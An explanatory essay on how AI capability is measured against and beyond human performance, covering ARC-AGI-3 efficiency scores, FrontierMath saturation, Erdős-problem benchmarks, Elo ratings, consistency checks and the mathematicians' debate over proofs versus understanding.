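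When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, at 0.50%. A machine that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would score 4%, so Opus 4.6 must have failed levels worth at least seven-eighths of the total weight. It scored low mainly because it couldn't solve the games. By September, Astra finished nearly all of them, so its score reflected how efficiently it played.

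### The person behind the median

Ten members of the public try each environment. The human reference for a level is the median number of moves among those who finished it, or the slower of the middle two results if the number of finishers is even. If only four of the ten finish a level, the reference comes from the third-best of the ten, who is clearly better than a typical player. On an easy level that everyone finishes, it comes from an ordinary player. "Median human" therefore refers to a stronger player on hard levels than on easy ones.

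The paper's statement that people can solve 100% of the environments doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. The ARC Prize Foundation required at least two of the ten people to finish an environment before including it, though six or more people finished many of them.

The reference has changed since the launch. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that until 14 April 2026 the scoring compared machines with the second-best person on each level and capped the score at 1.0. The Foundation then switched to the median finisher, raised the cap to 1.15 and republished fifteen games. If the second-best person needed 15 moves, the median finisher 24 and a machine 30, the machine's score on that level would rise from 25% to 64% without any change in how it played. Scores from before that date can't be compared with later ones without recalculation.

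Critics also dispute what the score measures. People see a coloured picture, while a language model usually receives a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines ARC-AGI-3 scores. The ARC Prize Foundation had argued that perception wasn't the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with software that researchers had built for the benchmark, and 0% without it. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. The first result shows that the model could solve such games from the data it received, but the software may have helped partly by making the grid easier for the model to read.

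The efficiency score counts only moves, so it ignores time, computation and anything else the machine does between moves. A system that ran for an hour before each move could still get a perfect score. The Foundation publishes the cost of each run next to the score.

The rule caps a machine's score once it uses about 7% fewer moves than the human reference. A machine that needs half as many moves gets the same score, and so would one that found the shortest possible solution. *Witness* also reports uncapped scores to show such differences.

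### The four scales compared

| Scale | People needed | At the top end | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles on ten faculties | A large, representative sample of educated adults | Stops at 100% once the machine beats the whole sample | The tasks measure the faculties they are named after |
| World-population rarity | Test results from some groups, extrapolated to everyone | Stops near 9.9 with base 10, where one person alive succeeds | A language model can estimate how untested people would do |
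| Time horizon | A few skilled professionals for each task | No fixed end, but estimates become very uncertain when few tasks are hard enough | Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI in a regular way |
| Efficiency in moves | Ten members of the public for each environment | Stops at 100%, with no credit on a level for using more than about 7% fewer moves than people | Needing fewer moves shows better learning |

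The scales measure different things, so a machine can be high on one and low on another. Suppose a system solves software tasks that take professionals a week but needs four times as many moves as people in an unfamiliar game. It has a long time horizon but scores about 6% for efficiency. These results are consistent because the time horizon concerns work the system has been extensively prepared for, while the efficiency score concerns learning something new.

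Time horizons are the only one of the four without a built-in maximum, but they still depend on how long people take. If nobody has ever finished a task, its human time is a guess. If the task would take one expert longer than a career, it is unclear what the guess even means, since the work would have to pass from one person to another.

### One number for an uneven set of abilities

A single summary number is convenient but can hide important weaknesses. Suppose one machine is at the 80th percentile on all ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues describe, while another is at the 99th percentile on eight of them and at the 4th on attention and social cognition. Both average 80. The first could probably do a wide range of office jobs fairly well, while the second might write an excellent report but miss a customer's complaint in the middle of an email.

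Averages are less risky for people, because their abilities tend to go together. The abilities of AI models also do, to some extent. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed AI models' scores on twelve benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Much of this factor reflected the models' release dates. But when Zhu left out one benchmark and predicted its scores from the others, three factors did slightly better than one with linear methods, which were the most accurate. With more complex methods, one factor did better. One number therefore captures a large part of the differences between AI models, but probably not all of them.

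The remaining differences can change which model comes first. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score with an arbitrary unit. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. When Epoch AI calculated the index for mathematics alone, Astra scored 170. For software engineering alone, it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A company that chose a model for software engineering by its overall score would therefore have picked the weaker one.

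A high index score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. An employer would learn more from a list of the abilities a job requires, with the minimum level for each and whether the model reaches it.

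## Measuring performance that no person has matched

A list of job requirements is based on how people do the job, so nobody can write one for work that no person has done. Once a machine beats the best human performance on record, that record shows only that the machine is at least that good. Scales that rank performance against a population also end at about the level of the best person, and the record may rise as people learn from machines. Ranking two machines that are both above the record requires a measure that doesn't depend on human scores.

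### How a faulty answer key hides ability

The simplest way to measure performance that no person has matched is to keep using the old test without the human scores. This works only while the machines still miss some questions. Once they miss almost none, the test is saturated and can show little further improvement, which is called a ceiling effect. This ceiling is a limit of the test and is separate from the limit of human ability.

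Scores often stay below 100% because some official answers are wrong. If 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, a machine that answers every question correctly will score 97%.

| Machine | Questions it really gets wrong | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 96.0% |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 96.9% |
| C | None | 97.0% |
| D | None, and it can solve far harder ones | 97.0% |

Machine B makes a tenth as many mistakes as machine A but scores less than one percentage point higher, and nobody could tell machines C and D apart. A score of 99% would be a warning sign, because a machine could reach it only by repeating two-thirds of the mistakes in the official answers, perhaps because it saw those answers during training.

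Benchmark saturation is an old problem. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), the best accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points the next year.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 from launch to saturation

Epoch AI added Tier 4 to its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, when models were becoming too good at the first three tiers. The Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reports that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the 50 problems. Each spent some weeks on a piece of research and condensed it into a question whose answer a program could check. At launch, models had solved a total of three problems across all attempts, partly by relying on assumptions they hadn't justified. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve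 some of the problems for decades.

| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Revised | 97.6% |

Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, fourteen months after its launch.

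The test changed during those months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 models were allowed ten times as much text to work with, because they kept running out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If the official answers to all 19 had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original version. The repairs may therefore explain some of the later rise, but they can't explain most of a climb from 5% to 97.6%.

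Two of the remaining 43 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 out of 41, and Fable 5's 90.2% means it solved 37. A difference of three problems is too small to show how much better Astra is at this kind of mathematics. If the 41 were a random sample of similar problems, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from about 87% to almost 100%.

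Models may also have reached some answers in ways the problems' writers didn't intend. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that the model apparently solved with a shortcut from a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

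### Problems that nobody had solved

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one works only until models solve that too, and the people who write it have to know the answers. Unsolved problems avoid both difficulties. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* collects 68 conjectures, posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them because a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

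GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but this didn't count because the $405 cost was over the limit. Further attempts with larger budgets brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra solved one conjecture in six out of six attempts and two others in only one out of three, so a single attempt can miss a problem that a model can solve.

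The fixed list addresses a problem raised by the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote: "Successes are announced and failures are not." If a company announces ten solutions without disclosing how many problems it tried, nobody can calculate a success rate. Here the rate is two out of 68, which at $300 per attempt implies a cost of about $10,000 per solution.

The benchmark has a floor as well as a ceiling, since four models that probably differ in ability all scored zero. Scores also depend on skill in writing Lean, so a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while rebuilding standard results missing from Lean's library.

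Open problems also run out. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. That count includes solutions found outside the benchmark's limits, so the 25% solved isn't comparable with Astra's 3%. Later models may learn published solutions in training, and testers will then have to drop those problems. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), has warned that good open problems are being mined in a "non-renewable fashion".

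### Checking a result that people couldn't find

Two results from 2026 show how much easier checking can be than solving. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Each rule has a quantity called its Jacobian determinant. The conjecture was that if this is a nonzero constant, another rule of the same kind always reverses the first.

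In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Mathematicians had failed to find one for 87 years. Anyone with ordinary algebra software can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse. Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the example was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

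The other result concerns a conjecture Erdős made in 1931 about sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} are examples, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this in 27 hours, for $405, by proving that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^*n*.

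Here nobody can check the result by looking at one set, so confidence in it depends on the software Lean. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches Erdős's question, which is why Bloom chose or reviewed the statements. Adamczewski and Bloom add that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" Astra's proofs, so people can know that a result is true before anyone understands it well.

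### Contests between machines

Researchers can test machines against each other when a task has a winner. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines researchers in 1970 who ask grandmasters to grade a chess program's moves. This would have worked for decades but would have failed once programs found winning moves that grandmasters thought were mistakes. Chess programmers avoid the problem by playing programs against each other and rating them by their results.

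The usual method is the Elo system. If player A has rating *R*_A and player B has rating *R*_B, A's expected score per game is

*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With equal ratings, the expected score is 0.5. A player who is 400 points ahead has an expected score of 10/11, or about 91%, which is ten points for every one the opponent takes. An 800-point lead gives 99%. After each game, a player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score, *E* the expected one and *K* a number that sets the size of the adjustment. If *K* is 10, beating an equally rated opponent adds five points.

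The Elo scale has no fixed top, but draws can limit how high ratings go. Suppose two programs play almost perfectly, drawing 98% of their games, and the stronger one wins the rest. The stronger program never loses, but its average score is 0.51, which corresponds to a lead of only seven points. In checkers, perfect play leads to a draw, so ratings can't separate perfect programs.

Elo also assumes that one number describes each player's strength. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet lost to human amateurs. No set of ratings can put KataGo above the amateurs, the amateurs above the new program and the new program above KataGo. Strong human players then learned the new program's strategy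 and beat KataGo with it, so a program can be far stronger than people in ordinary games and still have a weakness that people can exploit.

### Checking for contradictions

Many questions can't be scored by a win or a known answer. Testers can still check whether a machine's answers to related questions are consistent. If it gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election and a 45% chance of not winning, the two figures add up to 115% instead of 100%, so their errors must total at least 15 percentage points, whatever the true chances are.

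Researchers can show that a model is wrong somewhere, without knowing the right answer, by finding answers that are inconsistent with each other. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used this method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found a strong chess program that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse over time and then better again, but a record can't get worse. In a legal test, a model granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record.

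But consistency is weak evidence of ability. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance never violates the election check, and someone with a mistaken theory may apply it consistently. Training a machine to avoid contradictions may make it more consistent without making it more accurate. These checks can give a minimum for a machine's errors, but they can't show that it surpasses people.

### Waiting for the outcome

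Another option is to measure real-world outcomes. Manheim gives the example of self-driving cars, which have fewer accidents than human drivers. Accidents can be counted even if no one understands the car's decisions, but the count only covers the conditions in which the cars operate. Because the cars obey speed limits, the count doesn't show whether they could drive safely at speeds no person could manage.

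Rare outcomes take a long time to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would need 27.5 years, and the manufacturer would have replaced the software many times by then.

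In medicine, a program that outperforms doctors can look worse than them until patients' outcomes are known. If it detects a cancer that no doctor can see on a scan, a test marked by doctors counts the finding as a false alarm, and only a later check on the patient can show that the program was right. Treatment advice is harder to evaluate, because doctors will reject advice they think is wrong, and then nobody learns whether it would have worked. A controlled trial could show this, but doctors would have to give patients a treatment they believe is worse.

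### When people are the judges

For essays, designs and business plans, someone usually has to judge which result is better, and the judge's mistakes limit the measurable lead. Suppose a machine's work is always better than a person's, but the judge picks the wrong one 10% of the time. The machine wins 90% of comparisons, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 382 points. If the machine improves but the judge still errs 10% of the time, the measured lead stays the same. If the judge can't see the difference, the machine wins half the time and appears equal to the person.

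Expert judges can also measure qualities that software can't. A proof checker would accept a correct proof however badly it was written. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty specialists grade anonymous solutions to ten problems that people had already solved in at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that runs Astra with much more computation, solved nine, for $1,888. But only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores for the writing.

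*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses human judgement for a wider range of work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures the share on which judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra had saturated Tier 4 two months earlier, so a model can produce mathematical results beyond those of any person and still fail most ordinary freelance projects.

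The human standard is one professional's work on each project, which may be far from the best anyone could do. A second professional wouldn't score 100% against it. If judges always had to pick a winner between two equally good pieces of work, each professional would win half the time, so human parity would be 50%. Counting ties as successes raises that figure, but the two AI scores don't show by how much. The index also gives the same credit to work that is slightly better than the professional's as to work that is ten times better.

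Persuasion avoids part of this problem, because skill can affect people who don't recognise it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are an outcome, and a donor may well give without noticing how good the argument was.

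This is good evidence that AI outperformed those experts under the study's conditions, but it doesn't show that AI is more persuasive than any person could be. Debate champions practise winning formal debates, which is a somewhat different skill from changing a stranger's mind, so the most persuasive people may be in sales or politics. Donations also have an upper limit, since people can't give more than they have. A misleading argument scores as high as an honest one on the study's measures if it works equally well.

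### What "beyond human" means for an unsolved problem

A machine that solves an open problem has done something no person had done before. How strongly this suggests that people couldn't have done it depends partly on how hard they had tried. Suppose a specialist who spends a month on a problem has a 2% chance of solving it. If 20 specialists try independently, the chance that all of them fail is 67%, so their failure is only weak evidence that the problem is beyond human ability. If 500 try, the chance falls to about 1 in 24,000. But attempts aren't independent, because mathematicians learn the same methods and may all overlook the same idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Others, such as the unit distance conjecture, had been the subject of many papers.

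The machine's effort also matters. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협*, published on the Korean news site inews24, 홍 (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours, thousands of AI agents and about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. Someone who wrote 1,000 words an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need about 50,000 years to write that much. The comparison is crude, because the agents may have read much of that text rather than written it, but the figure of 88 hours greatly understates the effort.

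People may also have done part of the work. A day before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had published AI-assisted results on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of joining in after it heard of their progress and of copying an approach they had developed over months. OpenAI denied having had access to his research, but 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), in *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), reports that the company couldn't entirely rule out an indirect role for user data in training. If the AI did benefit from that approach, its result shows more about what AI can add to recent human ideas than about what it could do without them.

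A claim that a machine has exceeded human ability should include the date, the known human attempts, the machine's budget and any human help. With that information, "no one had solved this after decades of work by specialists" is a strong claim, although a person might still have solved it the following year.

### Solving problems and understanding them

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, objected to measuring AI by famous problems. Their declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. They argued that producing proofs faster and faster could destroy the conditions that give rise to new ideas. One signatory, Stanislav Smirnov, told China Newsweek that models had become so strong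 that suitable benchmarks were hard to find. He compared AI to an excavator at an archaeological dig, which works faster than people with trowels but may smash the artifacts they are looking for.

A proxy is useful as long as it correlates with what it stands for. A person who proves a famous conjecture has usually spent years developing ideas that others can use, so a proof has been good evidence of understanding. A machine may produce the proof without giving people such ideas. Testers face the same problem when they infer a human-like ability from a machine's IQ score.

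Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign it, and explained why in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). He sees a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He doesn't think the second group, for whom a solved problem is more than a proxy, has the wrong attitude.

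Proofs and Prompts published two further replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have long relied on theorems they haven't fully absorbed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can master. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities reward mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to build institutions around output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

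In Nguyen's example, mathematicians use a classification that no individual fully understands, but specialists do understand its parts. When a machine produces a new proof, perhaps nobody will understand any of it at first. Researchers could measure understanding directly by having mathematicians study a machine's proof and then testing them on related problems, much as Schut and colleagues did when they taught grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero. A second group should study a human explanation of the same result, or none at all, so that the researchers can tell how much the first group learned from the machine's proof.
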